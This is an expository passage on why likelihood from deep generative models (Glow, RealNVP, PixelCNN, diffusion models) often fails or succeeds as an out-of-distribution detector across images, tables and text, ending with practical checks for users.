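Glow scores well on held-out CIFAR-10 images and never seems to generate house numbers, which may suggest that its density is not badly wrong. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath use a counting example to show that a small error can be enough to make foreign inputs more probable than ordinary ones. Suppose the true distribution is uniform over a million ordinary inputs, and the foreign distribution is uniform over 10,000 others. If a model moves 1% of the probability from the ordinary inputs to the foreign ones, each ordinary input has a probability of 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ and each foreign one has 1.00 × 10⁻⁶.

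Every foreign input now outranks every ordinary one, so the AUROC is zero. Yet 99% of the model's samples are still ordinary, and its average held-out log-likelihood is only 0.01 nats below the best possible. With 100 foreign inputs instead of 10,000, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough to reverse the ranking, and it lowers the average log-likelihood by 0.0001 nats. The smaller the foreign set, the smaller the error needed. Smooth images plausibly form a much smaller set than textured ones, because far more combinations of pixels look textured than look smooth.

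We can roughly estimate the error for real images from the Glow scores that Nalisnick and colleagues published. The entropy of SVHN is at most 2.057 bits per dimension, or 6,319 bits per image, so if we treat SVHN as a set of equally likely images, it has at most 2⁶³¹⁹ members. The Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gives each of them a probability of about 2⁻⁷³³⁹, so their total probability is at most 2⁻¹⁰²⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰⁷. Glow could be exactly right about everything else and still produce the inversion by misplacing this much probability. No held-out test could detect an error this small, and nobody would ever see a house number among the samples.

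The same arithmetic also supports the other side. Suppose the process that produced CIFAR-10 has a tiny chance ε of including a picture like those in SVHN, perhaps because someone mislabels a photograph. Such a picture is then more probable than a typical CIFAR-10 image if −log₂ ε is smaller than the difference between the two entropies in bits. If CIFAR-10 has just 0.1 bits per dimension more entropy than SVHN, the difference is 307 bits, and a chance of 10⁻⁹² is enough. A perfect model would then assign higher likelihood to house numbers than to ordinary photographs. The disagreement therefore depends on whether the true probability of including such a picture is zero or just very small, which no feasible sample of images could determine.

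### What noise does to the supports

Le Lan and Dinh accept that one could assume CIFAR-10 and SVHN are disjoint, but argue that even the slightest Gaussian noise in either would make them overlap, because a Gaussian has positive density everywhere. They are also wary of intuitions about density in high dimensions, and point out that nobody knows in general whether anomalies lie outside the support.

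Their own results depend on this point, because they assume a density that is positive throughout the input space. A smooth, invertible change of variables multiplies the density by a positive factor, so a density of zero stays zero. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath therefore object that no such change can rank an input outside the support above one inside it.

The reply about noise is correct but does not show that density scoring fails. Suppose that a house-number image differs from every possible CIFAR-10 photograph by at least 50 grey levels in each of its 3,072 values, and that the noise has a standard deviation of one grey level. The true density at the house-number image is positive, but its logarithm is about 3.8 million nats lower than at a typical noisy photograph. Scoring by the true density would easily detect the image. The uniform noise that researchers normally add to pixel values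 does not create any overlap, because different images still occupy separate cubes.

To show that the principle is at fault, a critic would have to show that the true density of house numbers is high, not just positive. The estimation-error account requires only that the true density be lower on house numbers than on ordinary photographs, so the supports can overlap.

Estimation error cannot explain the failure in the textbook fits. Heinrich's exponential model has a known mean of 1, so it has no estimation error, and his triangular data lie between 0 and 2, where every value is a possible decay time. The likelihood still cannot show that the triangular data did not come from the model. If estimation error does explain the ranking of house numbers, that failure has a different cause from the one in physics.

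### Models that fill the gap between clusters

The estimation-error account is more convincing if it includes a reason why networks' errors favour particular foreign images. Song and colleagues point to misspecification, meaning that no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the true distribution. In their example, the data form two equal clusters centred on −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the model is a single Gaussian. Maximum likelihood gives the model a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1.

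| | Density at 0 | Density at −1 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 8 × 10⁻²² | 2.0 |
| Fitted Gaussian | 0.40 | 0.24 |

An input at 0 therefore gets the highest score, although ordinary data almost never occur there. More data would not help, because a single Gaussian cannot have two peaks. The model describes data drawn from the fitted Gaussian better than data from the distribution it was trained on. The KL divergence to the model is zero from the fitted Gaussian and 1.61 nats from the training distribution.

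Maximum likelihood encourages this kind of error. A model that assigns zero density where data occur has an infinite KL divergence, but one that puts some density in an empty gap loses only a little density elsewhere. A mixture of two Gaussians would fix the example, as expected if the fault lies in the estimate. Song and colleagues consider misspecification likely for images because image distributions are complex, but their example does not show that house numbers lie in a gap between clusters of photographs.

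### What flows learn from pixels

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, look for the cause in the design of the networks. They studied flows built from coupling layers, such as Glow and RealNVP, an earlier flow of similar design. A coupling layer works as follows:

1. It divides the values in an image into two groups and leaves the first group unchanged.
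2. A neural network reads the first group and computes a shift t and a scale s for each value x in the second.
3. The layer replaces x with (x + t)eˢ.

The volume term is the sum of the s values, so training favours large scales. But a large scale also magnifies x + t, and the latent Gaussian gives low density to large values. The flow can use a large scale without losing that density only if x + t is close to zero, which means −t must predict x accurately. If the typical error is 0.1, the layer can multiply x + t by 10 and gain 2.3 nats per value, and if it is 0.01, the layer can multiply by 100 and gain 4.6. An image therefore gets a high likelihood when its pixels are easy to predict, regardless of what it shows.

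In the usual design, the two groups alternate in a checkerboard pattern, so the network can predict each pixel from its neighbours, much as a PixelCNN does. A RealNVP trained only on FashionMNIST's pictures of clothing predicted the pixels of MNIST's handwritten digits well in this way.

Kirichenko and colleagues then split each image into a top half and a bottom half, which removed most of the neighbouring pixels a layer could use for prediction. The first layer predicted the bottom half poorly, but later layers reconstructed the half they were not given almost perfectly, even for digits. They could do this because the first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer decoded it. Kirichenko and colleagues call this coupling-layer co-adaptation, and it also works for images of any kind.

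To test whether these mechanisms cause the inversion, they built flows in which both were harder to use. One version passed information through three layers before it could return to the same part of the image. Another had a narrow bottleneck in the prediction network. With either change, flows trained on FashionMNIST gave clothing a higher average likelihood than digits. Narrower bottlenecks lowered the likelihood of the digits and left that of the clothing about the same. Flows trained on CelebA also improved, but still gave SVHN slightly higher likelihoods than faces.

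Changing the architecture changed the ranking, which is good evidence that the architecture contributes to the inversion. It does not fully explain the inversion, which persisted in the CelebA flows. Kirichenko and colleagues only conjecture that their conclusions extend to flows without coupling layers.

Their explanation also implies that training likelihood alone cannot determine which foreign images score highly. They prove that for any bounded density and any finite set of foreign points, another density matches it exactly at the training points and is as high as desired at the foreign ones. To construct it, they keep the original density in tiny balls around the training points and move the remaining probability to tiny balls around the foreign points. Such an extreme model would fail on held-out data, but the counting example shows that moving far less probability can also reverse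 the ranking.

Networks can represent a better solution if the training objective favors one. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath trained PixelCNN++ networks to raise the likelihood of FashionMNIST and lower that of MNIST at the same time. The AUROC rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the average held-out log-likelihood of FashionMNIST fell only from −1,550 to −1,562, or about 0.02 bits per dimension. This method requires digits during training, so it does not solve the problem for unforeseen inputs. The result also shows that held-out likelihood has little to do with the failure, because the networks that ranked the two datasets backwards had a slightly higher held-out likelihood.

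### Thin regions of high density

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* describes how a network can give foreign images a high density and never generate them. Its example is a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The Gaussian for ordinary data is a thin sheet, with standard deviations of σ, σ and ε. The Gaussian for foreign data is a thin thread, with standard deviations of ε, σ and ε, and it holds only a small share δ of the probability. The density at the centre of the thread is about δσ/ε times the density at the centre of the sheet. If σ is 1, ε is 0.0001 and δ is 0.001, the thread's centre has about ten times the density, although only one sample in a thousand comes from the thread.

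Local intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move from a point and stay where the density is concentrated. It is 2 for the sheet and 1 for the thread. A region with fewer such directions has less volume, so it can have a high density but negligible probability. This also explains why the inversion appears when the foreign images are simpler. If they filled more dimensions than the ordinary images, a high density would give them so much probability that the model would generate them.

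To use this idea in a detector, the team estimates the local dimension from the trained network. For a flow, they calculate how much the map from the latent Gaussian to the image stretches a small step in each latent direction. Because the map is invertible, every direction should in theory count towards the dimension, but many have almost no effect in practice, so they count only those whose stretching factor exceeds a threshold.

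For a diffusion model, they estimate the local dimension by adding slight noise to the image many times and recording the direction in which the network would move each noisy copy to remove the noise. These directions point back towards the concentrated region at right angles to it, so the number of independent ones estimates how many directions lead out of the region. Subtracting this number from the number of pixel values gives the local dimension.

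Both estimates need a threshold for what counts as zero. The team sets it so that the results for training images match a simpler estimate based on each image's nearest neighbours in the training set. The simpler estimate does not work for foreign images, because the training set contains no images of their kind. The final rule accepts an image only if its likelihood and its local dimension are both high. The table gives the AUROCs.

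| Ordinary images | Foreign images | Flow: likelihood | Flow: both | Diffusion: likelihood | Diffusion: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The local dimension clearly carries information that the likelihood lacks, though it helps much less with faces. The figures for the combined rule are somewhat generous because, for each false alarm rate, they use the pair of thresholds that detects the most foreign images, which a user could not know in advance. They also cannot fall below the figures for the likelihood alone, because setting the dimension threshold to zero gives the likelihood test. The diffusion estimates of dimension differ greatly from those of established methods, although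 the detector needs only their order to be right.

The geometric paper accepts that CIFAR-10 and SVHN do not overlap, but it rejects poor fit as the cause because out-of-distribution images also receive higher likelihoods than the network's own samples. A flow computes the exact density of its own samples, so density scoring can fail on image-like data even without estimation error. But this result concerns the flow's distribution, while Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath's claim concerns the distribution of real photographs. A network that wrongly put a thin spike of density on house numbers would show the same pattern. The geometric account is therefore best read as describing the error's shape, and the work on coupling layers helps to explain why the spike falls on smooth images.

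### When a worse fit detects better

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* uses a one-dimensional example to question whether better density models will solve the problem, as one might hope if estimation error is the cause. Ordinary data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and foreign data a Gaussian with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The model is a Gaussian with the same standard deviation and an adjustable mean μ. The table gives its misfit and AUROC for several values of μ, with a last column for foreign data centred on −2 instead.

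| μ | KL divergence from ordinary data to model | AUROC, foreign mean 2 | AUROC, foreign mean −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.919 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| −2 | 2 | 0.921 | 0.145 |

The best fit is μ = 0, but detection of the foreign data at 2 keeps improving as μ moves towards minus infinity and the misfit grows without bound. This is because the likelihood ratio between the two sources falls steadily from left to right, so the best detector treats larger values as more foreign. A Gaussian centred far to the left ranks inputs in almost exactly this way.

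The last column shows that a poor fit is not in itself an advantage. Moving the model to the left amounts to guessing that the foreign data are on the right, and it helps only when that guess is correct. Someone who thinks both sides equally likely does better with the accurate model, which has an average AUROC of 0.855, compared with 0.71 at μ = −1.

The paper also deliberately degraded a model of real data. The data were features that ResNet-50, an image classifier, computes from ImageNet photographs, and the model represented each class with one Gaussian. The paper gradually replaced the estimated covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which ignores how much the features vary and how they are correlated. The likelihood of ordinary images fell, but detection of images from unfamiliar classes improved at every step.

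A likely explanation is that the estimated covariance gives most weight to the directions in which ordinary features vary least. If a feature has a standard deviation of 0.1, a deviation of 0.3 adds 9 to the squared distance under the estimated covariance but only 0.09 under the identity matrix. The extra weight is useful only if the feature helps distinguish foreign images. The review *Machine Learning* describes a similar problem in flows, where low-variance directions can dominate the likelihood and foreign data can lie closer to the peak than ordinary data along those directions.

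Larger networks gave mixed results. Among RealNVP flows of different sizes trained on CelebA, those with the lowest held-out likelihoods detected CIFAR-10 images poorly. Detection improved as the likelihood rose, but eventually worsened again. A Diffusion Transformer, a much larger model trained on ImageNet, detected photographs of plants and animals from the iNaturalist collection reasonably well but failed badly on close-ups of textures. It could often reconstruct noisy textures accurately without having trained on them, just as the flows could predict the pixels of unfamiliar digits.

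These experiments do not refute the estimation-error account. The two Gaussians overlap everywhere, and Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath had already shown that a wrong model can beat the right one when the distributions overlap. If the supports are disjoint, the true density has an AUROC of 1. None of the flows or feature models came close enough to the true density to test that prediction.

The experiments undermine the hope that better models will fix the problem in practice. A model can raise its held-out likelihood by fitting in-distribution images better while its error on out-of-distribution images stays the same or grows. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh's PixelCNN scored 3.12 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, much better than Glow's 3.464, but it still assigned SVHN a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10, by 0.99 bits per dimension compared with Glow's 1.075. At that rate, the model would reach the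 entropy of CIFAR-10, which cannot be negative for discrete pixels, before the gap closed.

If the supports are disjoint, detection depends only on where the in-distribution support ends, not on the density inside it. Maximum likelihood is a poor way to learn that boundary because it barely penalises small amounts of probability outside it. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath therefore suggest changing the architecture or the training objective. They cite a 2020 experiment in which Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced Glow's convolutional layers, which process neighbouring pixels together, with fully connected ones. The altered network detected out-of-distribution images better, although its likelihoods were worse.

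## Where low likelihood does flag unfamiliar data

Another option is to keep maximum likelihood but change what the network models. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Yifan Ding and colleagues fit a density to an image encoder's features instead of to pixels. Low likelihood then often marks unfamiliar images, and they conclude that likelihood is "not inherently flawed". Density scoring also works on most tables of measurements and on some kinds of text.

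### Computing a likelihood from a diffusion model

At every noise level, a diffusion model learns the direction in which the density of the noisy data rises fastest. The probability-flow equation turns these directions into a velocity f for each point z and time t. Following the velocity from t = 0 to t = 1 carries a data point along a smooth path to a point in a known Gaussian. The log-density at the start of the path is

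ln p₀(z(0)) = ln p₁(z(1)) + ∫₀¹ ∇·f(z(t), t) dt.

The divergence ∇·f is the rate at which neighbouring paths spread apart. If they spread, the density was higher at the start. Suppose the data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and the flow doubles every value, which produces a standard Gaussian. A data point at 0.5 ends at 1, where the log-density is −1.419. Adding ln 2 = 0.693 to account for the spreading gives −0.726, the log-density of the original Gaussian at 0.5.

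The divergence is a sum with one derivative per feature, so computing it exactly is slow when there are hundreds of features. Ding and colleagues estimate it with a vector v of random +1s and −1s. If J is the matrix of derivatives of f, then vᵀJv equals the divergence on average. For example, if J has rows (1, 2) and (2, 3), the divergence is the sum of the diagonal, 1 + 3 = 4. The estimate is 8 when the two signs in v agree and 0 when they differ, so it averages 4.

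The detector works in three steps:

1. A pre-trained encoder, whose weights stay fixed, converts each training image into a list of between 384 and 2,560 numbers.
2. A diffusion model learns the distribution of these lists, using ordinary images only.
3. The same encoder converts each new image, and the detector flags the image if the log-likelihood of its features falls below a threshold.

### Results on image features

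The ordinary images came from ImageNet-1K, the standard 1,000-class version of ImageNet. The foreign images came from four collections: OpenImage-O, Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-O, which is the most similar to ImageNet-1K. Ding and colleagues compared likelihood with two other scores that need no class labels. KNN is the distance from an image's features to their 50th nearest neighbour in the training set. Residual measures how much of the image's feature list lies outside the directions in which training features vary most. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the four collections.

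| Encoder | Trained with labels? | Likelihood | KNN | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | No | 0.638 | 0.666 | 0.655 |
| DINO | No | 0.872 | 0.873 | 0.900 |
| DINOv2 | No | 0.932 | 0.931 | 0.922 |
| ViT | Yes | 0.952 | 0.925 | 0.927 |
| Swin | Yes | 0.916 | 0.922 | 0.928 |
| ResNet50d | Yes | 0.832 | 0.897 | 0.867 |

With ViT, likelihood is clearly the best of the three label-free scores. A version that also uses class labels reaches 0.964, just above ViM's 0.962, the best result among nine other methods that use label information. But Ding and colleagues featured ViT because it had the highest average detection score of all their encoders. Likelihood came last of the three label-free scores on each of the five other encoders they tried that were trained with labels.

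Their only direct comparison of pixels with features is in histograms. Their pixel model ranks CIFAR-10 and SVHN in the wrong order, but a diffusion model trained on features from ResNet-18, a classifier of CIFAR-10 images, mostly ranks them correctly. Järve and colleagues used a similar method, also on ResNet-18 features, and obtained an AUROC of 0.933 for this pair, while Heng and colleagues' pixel model scored 0.091.

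Järve and colleagues had much less success on ImageNet-200, which has 200 classes. Their diffusion model's likelihood had an AUROC of 0.522 on out-of-distribution images that resembled the in-distribution ones and 0.638 on more distant ones. KNN scored 0.816 and 0.932 on the same features, so the features contained the necessary information but the likelihood didn't reflect it. Even a Gaussian that ignored correlations did better than the diffusion model, with 0.709 and 0.772. Järve and colleagues suspect that their network was too small or poorly trained for 200 classes.

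That would fit a test by Ding and colleagues, who trained diffusion models of different sizes on DINOv2 features. The models that assigned higher likelihoods to held-out ordinary images were better at detecting foreign images. This pattern does not always hold. In an experiment described earlier, deliberately worsening a Gaussian's fit to ResNet-50 features improved detection.

### What the encoder contributes

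In the table, changing the encoder matters far more than changing the score. The clearest example is a medical test with healthy tissue as the in-distribution data and tumours as the out-of-distribution data. Likelihood had an AUROC of 0.894 on features from Uni, an encoder trained on microscope images of tissue, but only 0.613 on features from DINO, which was trained on everyday photographs. The test images and the method were the same, so the improvement came from Uni's training on tissue.

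An encoder can supply this kind of knowledge even when the density model is trained without labels. The ResNet-18 in the CIFAR-10 experiments had learned from labels which differences between images separate a cat from a truck, and it could ignore many others. The ViT encoder was trained on ImageNet-21K, which is much larger than ImageNet-1K, so it may have learned to recognise some of the objects that count as out-of-distribution in the test.

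Järve and colleagues prove that scoring inputs by density gives the highest possible AUROC if foreign inputs are uniform in the chosen representation, and they conjecture that some transformation can always make them uniform. If ordinary inputs have density p and foreign inputs have density q, an invertible map that makes the foreign inputs uniform divides every density by q. The density of ordinary inputs then becomes p/q, the likelihood ratio.

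For example, take ordinary data from a standard Gaussian and foreign data from a Gaussian with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.5. Density scoring has an AUROC of 0.30. If we replace each value x by the probability that a foreign value is smaller than x, the AUROC rises to 0.70, the same as for the ratio with the correct denominator. The new variable contains the same information as the old one, but choosing it required knowledge of the foreign data. An encoder can build in similar knowledge less precisely, although it is not an invertible map and nobody designs it for one particular foreign source.

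Ding and colleagues' claim is therefore correct if it means that a density threshold can be a good detector in a suitable space. Their results do not show that low likelihood is in itself a sign of unfamiliar data. They even found a reversal in feature space, where iNaturalist photographs had higher likelihoods than ImageNet photographs in most pairs when MAE features were used, for an AUROC of 0.414. They acknowledge that the method is sensitive to the representation. Pixel scores are sensitive too. In *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) found that switching from red-green-blue to hue-saturation-value colours changed the scores of 20 CIFAR-10 images by between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per dimension.

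A detector that uses an encoder cannot flag a difference that the encoder has discarded. Encoders vary in how strongly they respond to new objects and to changes in image quality. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) therefore runs several diffusion detectors for different encoders and uses the result that most strongly indicates unfamiliar data. This needs a correction because adding detectors raises the chance of a false alarm. If five independent detectors each have a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 4.9%.

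### Tables of measurements

Low likelihood can sometimes flag unfamiliar data without an encoder. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) looked for reversals in 47 tabular data sets. They trained a flow called NICE on half of the normal rows and tested it on the other half and all the anomalies. They compared its likelihood with 13 other anomaly detectors.

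A low AUROC may only mean that the anomalies are hard to find, so they define a reversal relative to the other detectors. It occurs when

- the share of detectors with a higher AUROC than the likelihood exceeds β, and
- the smallest margin among those better detectors exceeds γ.

The tested values ranged from 8/13 to 12/13 for β and from 0.3 to 0.6 for γ. CIFAR-10 against SVHN easily meets the definition, because Glow's likelihood has an AUROC of 0.064 in one published test and several other detectors exceed 0.90.

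No table met the definition of a reversal at any setting. The second condition is very lenient, since one detector that barely beats the likelihood rules out a reversal however well the others do. But no detector beat the likelihood by more than 0.166 on any table, so using the largest margin instead of the smallest would still have produced no reversals.

The plain AUROCs support the same conclusion. The likelihood's AUROC fell below 0.5 on only one table, yeast, where it was 0.465 and eight of the other 13 detectors also fell below 0.5. Its average across all tables was 0.858, the highest of the 14 methods, and the runner-up averaged 0.836. Kim and colleagues used labelled anomalies from these same tables to choose each method's settings by average AUROC, so all the averages are somewhat optimistic.

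They also tested ten sets of features from images and text and found no reversals, but the likelihood was not always a useful detector. On features of film reviews, its AUROC was 0.501, about the same as chance, and the best of the other deep methods reached only 0.540.

### Dimension and correlation

Kim and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference between tables and images. The first is that tables have fewer dimensions. Most of their tables have fewer than 100 columns, while a small colour photograph has 3,072 values. If unfamiliar data have low enough entropy to score higher than ordinary data, each additional independent dimension with the same entropy advantage widens the gap.

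When the test data come from the Gaussian 10% narrower than the model, the AUROC of density scoring falls from about 0.47 in one dimension to 0.32 in 20 and 0.15 in 100. The reversal is milder in low dimensions but still occurs.

Their experiment with images shows the same pattern. They used independent component analysis to describe each image by a set of roughly independent features, and trained flows on different numbers of these features. The table gives the AUROCs.

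| Ordinary images | Foreign images | 1,024 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.231 | 0.314 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.121 | 0.471 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.852 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.998 | 0.948 |

Reducing the dimension moved every result towards 0.5, including the good ones, and did not turn any of the reversed pairs into successes. Dimension alone therefore cannot explain the average of 0.858 on tabular data.

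The second explanation is that flows exploit the strong correlations between neighbouring pixels, whereas columns in a table, such as age and blood pressure, are usually less correlated. To measure this, Kim and colleagues divided each data set's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the data really vary, by its number of features. The ratio was at most 0.02 for four image sets, compared with 0.42 for a table of satellite measurements and 0.70 for one from gamma-ray astronomy.

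The image features fit this explanation less well. The CIFAR-10 features had an intrinsic dimension of 23 out of 512, a ratio of 0.045. That is about ten times the ratio for CIFAR-10 pixels but far below the ratios for those two tables. Yet the likelihood had an AUROC of 0.953 on these features.

A third possibility is that anomalies in tables are seldom simpler than normal rows. Faults and frauds can take many forms, so they may be more scattered than normal behaviour, and density scoring detects scattered data well. Kim and colleagues note that the relative entropies of normal and anomalous rows are unknown for real tables, so their experiments cannot separate this explanation from the other two. They also exclude raw genetic data, which can have tens of thousands of highly correlated columns, so their results may not apply to such tables.

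### Noisy and blurred images

Damaged photographs allow a more controlled test because the pixels become more or less predictable while the subject stays the same. In *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) trained Glow on clean CIFAR-10 images and scored copies with 19 kinds of damage at five levels of severity. The likelihood was extremely sensitive to noise, but it was high for blurred and recoloured images. This matches the entropy account, since noise makes pixels harder to predict and blur makes them easier.

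The AUROC averaged only 0.577 across all kinds of damage. On a similar set of ImageNet images, where fewer of the kinds of damage involved noise, it was 0.362. Viviers and colleagues raised these figures to 0.693 and 0.645 with a two-sided score. It measures how many standard deviations the log-likelihood and the size of its gradient each lie from their training averages, then adds the two distances. They recommend likelihood alone only to users who expect nothing but noise.

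### Text

Researchers usually report the likelihood of text as perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, and a higher perplexity means a lower likelihood. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, used perplexity to flag unfamiliar text with Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. The last column gives the share of unfamiliar texts that the detector misses when its threshold accepts 95% of ordinary ones.

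| Foreign text | AUROC | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter posts | 0.99 | 3% |
| Covid | 0.90 | 69% |
| Clinical | 0.86 | 65% |
| 4chan posts | 0.65 | 73% |
| Company annual reports | 0.48 | 87% |

Perplexity's average AUROC was 0.776. It did better than two standard distance measures computed on the model's internal features, which averaged 0.678 and 0.653, but worse than the team's own feature-based method, which averaged 0.867. Using features instead of raw data therefore does not always improve detection. Perplexity may have done poorly on annual reports because their standard phrases are easy to predict, even for a model that has seen few such reports.

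Hofmann and colleagues also tested whether the perplexity of a translation or summarisation model's output can be used to detect unfamiliar input. The average AUROC was 0.723 for translation and 0.638 for summarisation. They attribute the difference to the number of acceptable outputs. A sentence has few good translations, so high perplexity suggests that something is wrong, but an article has many good summaries, so perplexity can be high even when the article is familiar.

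The pattern reverses for text written by language models. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) used several older language models to score human and machine answers to questions. The typical perplexity of the machine text was only 0.24 to 0.45 times that of the human text, so the unfamiliar machine text was more likely. Detectors that flag low perplexity had AUROCs of 0.891 to 0.931. The usual rule of flagging high perplexity would have scored about 0.07 to 0.11 on the same texts.

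Reversing the rule creates a new problem because formal human writing is also easy to predict. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) reports that detectors based on likelihood alone wrongly flag such writing, and that comparing the likelihood with that of a second model tuned on human text largely prevents this. With this correction, the AUROC for telling machine text from *New York Times* articles rose from 0.838 to 0.992, but the detector became worse at recognising text from different language models.

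### Conditions for practical use

Density scoring is a reasonable choice if the unfamiliar inputs that matter are harder to predict, or more scattered, than ordinary ones in the chosen representation. Sensor noise usually meets this condition, but blur, blank images and machine-written text do not. The representation must also preserve the differences that matter to the user.

A user can test these conditions before relying on a detector:

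1. *Set the threshold on held-out ordinary data.* A common rule is to accept 95% of them. With 1,000 held-out inputs, the true false alarm rate will usually be within about 1.4 percentage points of 5%. If held-out inputs score much lower than training inputs, the model has overfitted.
2. *Score several known foreign sources separately.* They should include simple inputs, such as blank or blurred images, as well as the faults the user expects. An AUROC well below 0.5 on any of them reveals a reversal that an average could hide.
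3. *Count the misses at the chosen threshold.* In the Pythia experiment, an AUROC of 0.90 on Covid text went with a miss rate of 69%.
4. *Run a simple rival on the same representation.* If KNN does much better, as it did on ImageNet-200, the density is discarding useful information.
5. *Keep some foreign sources for a final test.* Settings tuned on one source can fail on another, as Ren and colleagues found with their likelihood ratio.

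These checks cover only the foreign sources that the user thought to include. Hofmann and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work, since most plausible foreign inputs remain untested.

Even a detector that passes may raise mostly false alarms if foreign inputs are rare. With ViT features and a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images, Ding and colleagues' label-free likelihood caught 77% of foreign images on average. If 100 of every 10,000 images are foreign, this detector flags 77 of them along with 495 ordinary ones, so only 13% of its alarms are correct.
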